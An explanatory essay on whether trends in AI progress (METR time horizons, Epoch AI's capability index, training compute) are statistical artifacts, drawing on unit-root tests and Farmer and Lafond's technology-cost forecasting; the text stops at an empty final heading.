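# Are the trends and cycles in AI progress statistical artifacts?

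## What makes a trend or a cycle an artifact

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with time series, which are sets of dated measurements. A time series can show a trend, which is a lasting movement in one direction, or a cycle, which is a pattern of ups and downs that recurs with some regularity. Either is a statistical artifact if it comes from how people measured, selected or analysed the data rather than from the thing they measured. Economists encountered this problem long before AI researchers did, in series such as national income and share prices, and most of the vocabulary comes from economics.

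Much of the argument about where AI is heading is based on four patterns in data. Benchmark and time-horizon curves plot AI models' results on standard tests against the models' release dates. The best-known chart of this kind, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the research non-profit METR, plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The speed-up of 2024 is a bend in such curves, such as Epoch AI's plot of the best score so far on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from many benchmarks. Compute trend lines plot training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each leading model. The story of booms and winters is based on research funding over time and on looser signs of interest such as press coverage. The periods when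 these are low are called AI winters.

For any trend or cycle, we can ask whether the thing measured really changed, whether the pattern depends on how people measured it or chose the data, and whether the pattern supports a forecast. Answering yes to one question does not settle the others.

### Four sources of artifact

Changing a test can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its collection of 170 test tasks with one of 228. For models from 2023 onwards, the estimated doubling time (how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double) dropped from 165 days to 131. The two estimates used largely the same models, none of which had improved in the meantime. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably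 had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time is just inside the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days.

A measurement error can shift a trend without changing its slope. If every time horizon were twice as long as it should be, the line would be one doubling higher but equally steep. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human working times used to calculate the horizons. A systematic error of plausible size changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, the error would grow with task difficulty and change the slope.

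Tests also measure only a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives the example of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 would probably both get close to a perfect score, so a chart of WinoGrande results would level off there even though o3 is the better model. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

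The choice of data points can distort a trend as much as the measuring instrument can. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 by extending a line fitted to METR's data. The fit includes only the 10 of 32 models whose names contain the letters "gpt". This rule excluded OpenAI's o1 and o3, as well as GPT-3, which METR's data list as davinci-002. The resulting line may be close to the one that all 32 models would give, but selecting models by name doesn't ensure that.

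Most analysts follow a more sensible rule and keep only record-setting models, which scored higher than every earlier model. A series of records cannot fall. In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the latest record was Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points on 9 June. Twenty more models came out by the middle of August, but none entered the fit because none scored higher. By 13 August the extended trend line had reached 164.5. A two-month pause is well within the normal scatter, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date began at 161.2, but even a longer pause would not show in the fitted points until a model set a new record. Release frequency can also distort the trend, because a company that splits one improvement into five record-setting releases contributes five points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more frequent releases can look like faster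 progress for mechanical reasons, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the scores interpolated to daily values.

Whether growth looks explosive or steady also depends on the scale of the axis. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 curve steeply upwards on an ordinary axis and form a straight line on a logarithmic one, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. With physical quantities, the reader can convert one scale into the other. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of anything physical, so it is less clear what an equal distance on the axis means. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard tasks of each length are for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and tasks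 that take about 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on a logarithmic chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

Statistical analysis can introduce artifacts even when the data are perfect. For example, if you fit two joined straight segments to the smooth curve y = t² over ten years, the best fit has them meeting at year five. The curve has no abrupt change there, but the method requires a corner, and placing it in the middle gives the smallest errors. The same effect could produce a date for a speed-up in AI progress when growth was actually smooth. Epoch AI dated a bend in the ECI to April 2024, but it compared a two-segment line only with a single straight line and left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for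 later work.

A close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, for a similar reason. METR's original line through 15 record-setting models had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses the same 15 models to argue for a competing hypothesis. Almost any smoothly rising curve will have a high R² on data that rise throughout, and curves that are close together within the range of the data can separate quickly beyond it.

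### Patterns that are true of the past only

Some patterns survive all of these checks and still do not support a projection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply training compute by between 1,000 and 3,100. Even if the figure is exactly right, whether developers will do this depends on money, chips and electricity, and the past trend contains no information about how much of these will be available in 2031.

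*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a projection of this type. If the trend continued, the paper's capability score would rise by about 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend, and adds that the trend may have changed before.

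An analyst should remove a false pattern from the chart. A pattern that is true of the past but doesn't justify a projection stays on the chart as history, and the forecast needs a separate argument about causes.

### Two kinds of straight line

How far a true trend supports a forecast depends partly on what happens after a surprise. Statisticians distinguish two simple processes that produce straight lines. The first is a fixed trend, or trend-stationary series:

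yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t, a is the starting level, b is the slope and eₜ is a random shock. Each shock affects its own period only, and in the next period the series is back near the line. (In more general versions the shocks may take a few periods to fade, but they do fade.) The other process is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

Each value in the series equals the previous value plus the average step b and a shock, so the series has no fixed line to return to. Textbooks often distinguish this stochastic trend from a deterministic one. One such text, *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, notes that the two models look very similar on paper and differ only in whether the analyst has to subtract each value from the next to make the random part stationary.

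The two processes can look identical on a chart. Let y be the compute of the largest training run in each half-year, measured in doublings above its starting level, and let b be one doubling per half-year, a fourfold increase each year. The table gives ten invented values of y and the shocks that would have produced them under each process.

| Period | Value | Shock if fixed trend (a = 0, b = 1) | Shock if random walk (b = 1) |
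|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 6.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 7.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 8.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

A straight line fits these values with an R² of 0.998. The shocks in the two right-hand columns are about the same size, and neither column has a pattern that would rule out its process. Someone who saw only the ten values could not tell which process produced them.

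Now suppose that a shortage of chips in period 11 holds the largest run to an eighth of its expected size, a shock of −3 doublings. Both processes give y = 8 where the line would have given 11. From there the forecasts part, with a and b kept as they were:

| Period | Forecast from the fixed trend | Forecast from the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 17 |

Under the fixed trend, the shortage is over by period 12 and the largest run is back on the trend. Under the random walk, the largest run grows at the old rate from the lower level, so every later milestone arrives three periods (eighteen months) late, and in any given period the largest run is an eighth of what the fixed trend predicts. A chart of record-setting runs would show a gap after period 10 instead of the drop. The gap would end in period 12 under the fixed trend and in period 14 under the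 random walk.

Even without such an accident, forecasts are less certain under the random walk than under the fixed trend. Typical shocks in the example are about 0.17 of a doubling. If a and b are known, a forecast under the fixed trend typically misses by about that much, whether it is for the next period or for ten periods ahead. Under the random walk the shocks accumulate, so the typical miss grows with the square root of the distance, reaching 0.55 of a doubling after ten periods. The slope b is also harder to estimate under the random walk. The natural estimate is the last value minus the starting value, divided by the number of steps, which doesn't use the nine values in between.

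An analyst who suspects a fixed trend subtracts a fitted line from the data, while one who suspects a random walk works with the changes from period to period. *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a teaching text from Utrecht University, warns that the two procedures can give quite different results. The choice affects technology forecasts. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, for example, treat Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the falling prices of many technologies as random walks with drift.

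### Unit roots, breaks and spurious relations

A unit root makes shocks to a series permanent. Suppose a fixed share of each deviation carries over into the next period. If the share is one half, a shock of −3 shrinks to −1.5, then to −0.75, and soon disappears. If the share is exactly one, the shock stays at −3 for good and the series has a unit root, as every random walk does.

A structural break is a date when the level or slope of a series changes, so that a or b in the formula for the fixed trend takes a new value from then on. Breaks are rare, whereas a random walk has a small permanent change every period. In a short series, a fixed trend with one large break is easy to mistake for a random walk.

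Spurious regression is an apparently strong statistical relation between unrelated series. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold made the problem famous among economists in 1974, using pairs of independently generated random walks. Hays adds in *Time Series Analysis*, university lecture notes, that two series with fixed trends will also correlate spuriously, so AI benchmark scores would correlate with almost any price that rose over the same years.

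The relation between two wandering series is real when they are cointegrated, which means that the gap between one and a fixed multiple of the other stays bounded however far both wander. For example, gold prices in London and New York each wander, but traders close any large gap between them.

A spurious cycle is a wave-like pattern that comes from random shocks, or from the method an analyst used to remove a trend. Eugen Slutsky, a Soviet economist, produced convincing waves in the 1920s by averaging neighbouring random numbers. Each average shares most of its numbers with the next, so the averages rise and fall together in what looks like a cycle.

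### Power, and how few points there are

Formal tests exist for most of these properties. Each test starts from an assumption, for example that the series has a unit root or that its slope never changed, and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. A test's power is the chance that it rejects the assumption when the assumption is false.

How often a test detects a real effect depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and we test whether it is fair, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With ten tosses, the test rejects fairness only if there are nine or more heads, which happens 38% of the time with this coin. The other 62% of the time, the test fails to detect the bias. With thirty tosses, the threshold is twenty heads, and the test detects the bias 97% of the time.

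Failure to reject an assumption is therefore weak evidence that it is true, unless the test had a good chance of rejecting it if it were false. This problem is worse for trends because the rival assumptions can produce very similar data. If 90% of each deviation from a fixed trend carries over into the next period, shocks eventually fade, but about a third of a shock remains after ten periods. That is hard to distinguish from a unit root with only ten noisy values. On such a short series, a test that assumes a unit root will usually fail to reject it, and a test that assumes a fixed trend will often fail to reject that too. An author can therefore claim support for either assumption by running only the test that assumes it.

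AI series are mostly this short. METR's trend line since 2019 rested on 17 record-setting models in the older version of its data, and the January 2026 version had 11. Epoch AI's September 2026 lines pass through 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) and 10 earlier or simpler ones. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of the four measures in its report on acceleration, but warned that with about one year of data from before the reasoning models there was "limited statistical power to detect a break". The absence of a break is therefore weak evidence of steady progress on that measure.

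The points are also unevenly spaced, while both formulas above assume equal periods. Among Epoch AI's 13 reasoning models, the gap between consecutive records ranges from 16 to 104 days. Almost a year passed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the next record on the non-reasoning line, Claude 3 Opus. Analysts can adapt the formulas to uneven gaps or fill in the days between releases. Filling in turns the 13 reasoning-model records into more than 600 daily values but adds no new records, so analysts who test the daily values as independent observations will find breaks and trends far too easily.

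## Moore's law and technology prices as random walks

Technology prices are the best-tested precedent for the trend lines in AI. Researchers have yearly prices for dozens of products, in some cases over several decades, so they can check many forecasts against later prices. On a logarithmic axis, the prices of transistors, solar panels, and many industrial chemicals fall in roughly straight lines. These lines, like those in AI, could be fixed trends or random walks with drift.

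### Testing for a unit root

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test for a unit root in 1979. A series with a fixed trend tends to grow slowly after it has risen above the trend and quickly after it has dropped below, so its current level helps to predict its next change. The level of a random walk contains no such information. To check for it, the analyst calculates the change in each period, Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁, and fits the regression

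Δyₜ = c + dt + δyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The terms c and dt allow for steady growth. The coefficient δ equals the share of a deviation that carries over into the next period, minus one, so δ = 0 if the series has a unit root. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. Dividing the estimate of δ by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and the analyst rejects the unit root if this is far enough below zero. An augmented version of the test adds the changes of recent periods to the regression, because growth in one year is often correlated with growth in the next.

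In an ordinary regression with 25 observations, a t-statistic below about −1.7 is significant at the 5% level. In the Dickey–Fuller test, the threshold is −3.60. It is stricter because the analyst fits the trend to the same data being tested. Even a pure random walk crosses a line fitted through it, so it seems to return to that line. *Nonstationarity I*, a chapter of an online econometrics text, puts the average estimate of a random walk's carry-over from one period to the next at roughly 1 − 5.3/T, where T is the number of observations. With 20 observations, that is 0.74, while the true value is 1. The t-statistic also doesn't follow the usual bell curve, so Dickey and Fuller had to produce separate tables. With the ordinary threshold, an analyst would reject a true unit root more often than not.

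The KPSS test reverses the null hypothesis, so that a fixed trend is the null and a unit root is the alternative. The analyst fits a straight line and keeps a running total of the residuals (the gaps between the data and the line). Around a fixed trend, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the running total stays small. A random walk spends long stretches on one side of the line, so the total swings widely. The test statistic is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by T² and by the variance of the residuals. A value above 0.146 rejects the fixed trend at the 5% level.

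For the ten invented compute values that fitted both processes equally well, the Dickey–Fuller regression gives δ = −0.72, which would mean that nearly three quarters of each deviation disappears within one period. But the t-statistic is only −1.8, and with so few observations it would need to be about −4 to reject the null hypothesis. The KPSS statistic is 0.10, so neither test rejects its null hypothesis.

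The same difficulty arises with much longer series. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied the Dickey–Fuller test to 14 annual series for the US economy, some covering a century, and could not reject a unit root in 13. Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, recounts that many economists took this as support for "real" theories of the business cycle, in which recessions come from lasting changes in the economy's capacity to produce. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1990), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, suggested instead that the series may contain little information about unit roots. Kagalwala (2022), in *kpsstest*, likewise describes Dickey–Fuller tests as having low power. Pierre Perron also argued that a fixed trend with a rare break can look like a unit root. Rudebusch, in *Trends and random walks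 in macroeconomic time series*, re-examined the Nelson–Plosser series and found that the tests could not distinguish between models with and without a unit root, even though the models implied very different lifetimes for shocks.

In *Unit Roots in Real GNP: Do We Know, and Do We Care?*, Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989) doubted that any test could determine whether postwar US output has a unit root or a fixed trend. The entire abstract is "No, and maybe not." They showed that a small change in the number of terms in the model was enough to change the result from a unit root to a fixed trend. Their deeper objection is that the two processes differ only in how a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, which cannot be observed in any finite set of data.

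### Forecasting 53 technologies from the past

A forecaster can avoid this question by using past data to estimate how large forecast errors will be over the next five or ten years. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* They considered most of their series much too short for unit-root tests to be effective, since many had only 15 or 20 annual values. They therefore assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, and judged the assumption by the accuracy of its forecasts.

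Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including memory chips, beer, polystyrene and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, crude oil and motor gasoline. This selection makes the exercise somewhat easier than real forecasting, because they could see each complete series when they chose, while a forecaster in 1975 would not have known which technologies would keep improving.

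Farmer and Lafond used a method called hindcasting. They started from a past year and used only the six most recent annual costs up to that year, which give five yearly changes. They took the average change as the drift and projected it forward from the latest cost to every later year for which they had data. Then they moved forward one year and repeated the procedure. This produced 6,391 forecast errors for forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

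There are good reasons to trust such a check more than a unit-root test on each series. It measures how well the model forecasts, which is what people want it for. It also pools errors from 53 technologies, which can show whether uncertainty grows as a model predicts, while fifteen values for one chemical are too few to distinguish two processes. And a formula cannot score well merely by fitting past data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already tried several formulas on 62 technologies. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they removed it from the comparison.

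The 6,391 errors are not independent, since one bad year affects many overlapping forecasts. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same number of series and the same lengths, made the same forecasts on each, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

### How the errors grow

The size of the errors follows from the model in a few lines. Let y be the logarithm of cost, b the true drift and b̂ its estimate from the last m yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is yₜ + b̂τ. The actual value will be yₜ + bτ plus the shocks of the next τ years, so

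error = (b − b̂)τ + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Suppose that the shocks are independent and that each has standard deviation K. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the future shocks contribute K²τ. The estimate b̂ is an average of m changes and has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in b̂ by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total is

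variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The K²τ²/m term comes from not knowing the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point the second term is larger, and the typical (root-mean-square) error grows almost in proportion to τ. The table gives this error in multiples of K.

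| Years ahead | Drift known | 33 past changes | 16 past changes | 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

In the invented compute series, a forecaster who knew the drift typically missed by 0.55 of a doubling after ten periods. Having to estimate the drift from the ten observed changes would raise the typical miss to 0.77 of a doubling.

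K is also unknown, and the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes. Five changes will sometimes happen to be much alike. The estimate K̂ is then too small, and the later error looks enormous beside it. This matters because Farmer and Lafond divide each squared error by K̂² so that they can pool calm technologies with volatile ones. On average the result is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

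The correction (m − 1)/(m − 3) is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33. With three or fewer changes, the average is infinite. For the same reason, the scaled errors follow Student's t distribution, where extreme values are more common than in the bell curve.

### Shocks that carry on, and breaks

The observed errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, which here means that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They changed the model to

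yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where vₜ is the new shock in year t and a share θ of it arrives again the year after. The recording of data can produce this pattern without any help from the technology, because yearly averages of a random walk have autocorrelated changes even when the underlying steps are independent. Over long horizons the extra term multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), for a given size of yearly change.

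With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the overall size of the errors, so that agreement is unimpressive. It is more impressive that this single value gave roughly the right errors at all 20 horizons and the right distribution of large and small misses. When they estimated θ from the individual series, however, the weighted average was only 0.25, which is inconsistent with the pooled errors. They leave open whether the model is correctly specified, and suspect that θ differs between technologies.

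The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, with yearly changes scattered by about 15%. From 33 such changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the adjustment for autocorrelation, the formula would give little more than 1%.

The model has no structural breaks, although Farmer and Lafond see several clear ones in their data. Forecasts made shortly before a break went wrong, and those errors are pooled with the rest, so the observed error margins already include the average effect of breaks. Farmer and Lafond judge that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting impossible. The errors also shrank as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 changes to 16, which supports their judgement, because a short window would forecast best if drifts changed often and old data were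 misleading. This is reassuring about technologies in general but much less so about any single technology, which may be about to have the worst break of any in the data.

Forecasts have also erred in both directions. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress in the 53 technologies was somewhat slower than the hindcasts implied. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and trend models for six energy technologies. Every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

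### Fixed trends and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had fitted fixed trends to largely the same data two years earlier. They knew of the random-walk alternative but kept to fixed trends because people had traditionally stated the laws that way and because the errors were more stable. Solar prices had recently risen above the long-run trend, partly because materials had become more expensive, and their forecast has prices dropping sharply back to it within a year. A random walk with drift would have started from the higher price.

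Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecasts better on average than a fixed trend, especially over short horizons, where it matters most that the random walk starts from the latest value and the trend line may be some way from it. They also object that Nagy and colleagues needed ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons, whereas the random walk supplies a formula. The fact that errors grow with the horizon doesn't settle the question, because a forecaster using a fixed trend has to estimate its slope, and a mistake in the slope also causes larger errors further ahead. The case for the random walk therefore rests on its better forecasting record, which is an average across technologies.

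A second dispute concerns what drives the decline. In the general form of Moore's law used here, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed, based on the costs of building aircraft, that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar modules, the drop is about 23% per doubling. Wright's law suggests that people learn by making things, and that a government could lower the price of a technology by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law buying more would not affect the price.

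Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well in forecasting tests. Nagy and colleagues found Wright's slightly more accurate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 technologies with both laws in random-walk form. They again found only a slight advantage for Wright's, even though they had given it the true future production figures. Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, a law that depends on production gives the same forecasts as a law that depends on the date. For solar modules, multiplying Wright's coefficient by the growth of cumulative production gives a decline of 0.1209 a year in the logarithm of the price, compared with a direct estimate of 0.1213.

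Production does grow this steadily in most of the data. Cumulative production is smoother still, because adding up many years evens out yearly fluctuations. Any advantage of Wright's law would be visible only where production fluctuated sharply, which happened for few of the 51 technologies.

Regressions of cost on production can also be spurious. When Lafond and colleagues regressed the level of cost on the level of cumulative production, about half the technologies showed a standard warning sign, a close fit with strongly correlated successive errors. Rough tests generally found no cointegration, so cost and production did not seem to have a stable long-run relationship. Partly for this reason, they switched to yearly changes, but they conceded that taking changes in such a smooth series does not solve the problem. They consider the correlation between cost and production well established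 but the causal relation unproven. Lower costs may also increase production, since cheaper products sell more.

### What carries over to AI

A trend can have a real average rate and still support only vague long-range forecasts. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper a year over three decades, but the forecast for 2030 still had to include the possibility that prices would not fall at all. People who insist that an AI trend is real may therefore not disagree with those who insist that its extension to 2035 is very uncertain.

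Technologies that improve faster also seem to have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K, the size of the shocks, rises by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost. Milk production improved by 2% a year, with shocks of about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year in logarithms, with shocks of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. If AI follows the pattern, margins of error based on slow industries would be too narrow for it.

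The data on technology prices and AI progress are less alike. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1980 as in 2010, so its price can be compared across years. Farmer and Lafond also included products whose prices are harder to compare, such as television sets, which improved greatly in quality while the unit remained "one television". AI capability has no price or natural unit, and the tests used instead keep changing, as METR's task collection did. Training compute, which is a count of operations, is more like the technology data.

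AI series are also short, and many contain only record-setting models. Since records never fall, the spread of their steps is not an estimate of K. The error margins on solar module forecasts are credible largely because the same method had worked on dozens of other products. AI has no similar pool of independent series, because its many benchmarks mostly test the same models from the same few companies, and a single shock can move all of them together.

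## The exponential in METR's time horizons

METR has to estimate each AI model's time horizon, whereas the price of a solar module can be looked up. It fits a curve to each model's results on a set of tasks, then fits the straight line on its chart to the time horizons from those curves. Errors can come from the tasks, the human working times, the curves, or the line, and only some of these errors change the doubling time.

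### How METR estimates a horizon

METR first times professional software engineers on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier, typically with about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 collection, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

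AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually eight times each, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time t. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of one hour would then pass 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in March 2026, but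 its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour.

Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by drawing new random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data and repeating the fit on each sample.

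Last, METR fits an ordinary regression of log h on release date to the record-setting models. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope.

The method is a simplified form of item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from a table of right and wrong answers. Exam boards need such models because a student's percentage of correct answers depends on which questions the student was given. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a student with ability θ answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. The simpler Rasch model uses the same discrimination for every question.

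METR departs from this in two ways. It sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take, without using the AI results, and it lets the slope vary between AI models instead of between tasks. Fixing the difficulties this way lets METR express ability in minutes and hours. It also means that two tasks of the same length count as equally hard, even if every AI passes one and fails the other.

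Because each model's curve has only two parameters, better results can also lower a model's time horizon. METR (2026) notes that doing better on tasks a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Similarly, when METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point toward longer tasks.

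### Three versions of the trend

METR published its first chart in March 2025. It showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, it compared the doubling times on the old and new tasks for three periods:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
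| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both. The rest of the table shows that the starting year matters more than the tasks. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, while moving the start from 2019 to 2024 more than halved it on the new tasks. Anyone who quotes a doubling time without its period has left out the more important half of the information. (Whether the slope really changed in 2024 needs a separate test.)

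METR made the revision mainly to add long tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

By March 2026 the new collection was also nearly too easy. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the specific number literally. The same month METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra term that had flattened every curve slightly. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

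Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier collections, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time on METR's original chart was seven months, but both articles give it as four, which is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.

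A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024. The new figure alone is therefore not evidence that progress sped up during 2026. The figure also applies to tasks that a program can mark. METR also tried some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. For example, when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

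### Whether the method produces the line

Some critics suspect that the logistic curve itself produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend, so a constant doubling time "pops out almost tautologically".

This is partly true. Suppose METR spread its 228 tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours. That range covers nearly 17 doublings, so each doubling would contain about 14 tasks. If each year's best model solved 28 more tasks than the last, the time horizon would double twice a year. Exponential growth in the horizon would then be equivalent to steady growth in the number of tasks solved, and METR's choice of tasks would determine how many more tasks a model had to solve to double its horizon.

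But the method doesn't force the number of newly solved tasks to be steady. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it estimates the horizons without using release dates. If AI models had stopped improving in 2024, the same method would have produced a flat line from then on.

A reply to *How to game the METR plot* notes that many curves other than the logistic also fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. METR later tried about a dozen alternatives, including simple moving averages and curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the most accurate predictions for task families left out of the fit. Sharing the slope brings METR's method closer to the Rasch model.

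The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. When METR dropped its public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR also thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

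Even a large error of this kind in one model's horizon has a small effect on the slope of the trend, because horizons have grown about two-hundredfold since GPT-4. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when it came out in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in about 1,060 days, or roughly one every 138 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 35% lower and GPT-4's were correct, the doubling time would be 150 days.

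### What an R² of 0.98 is worth

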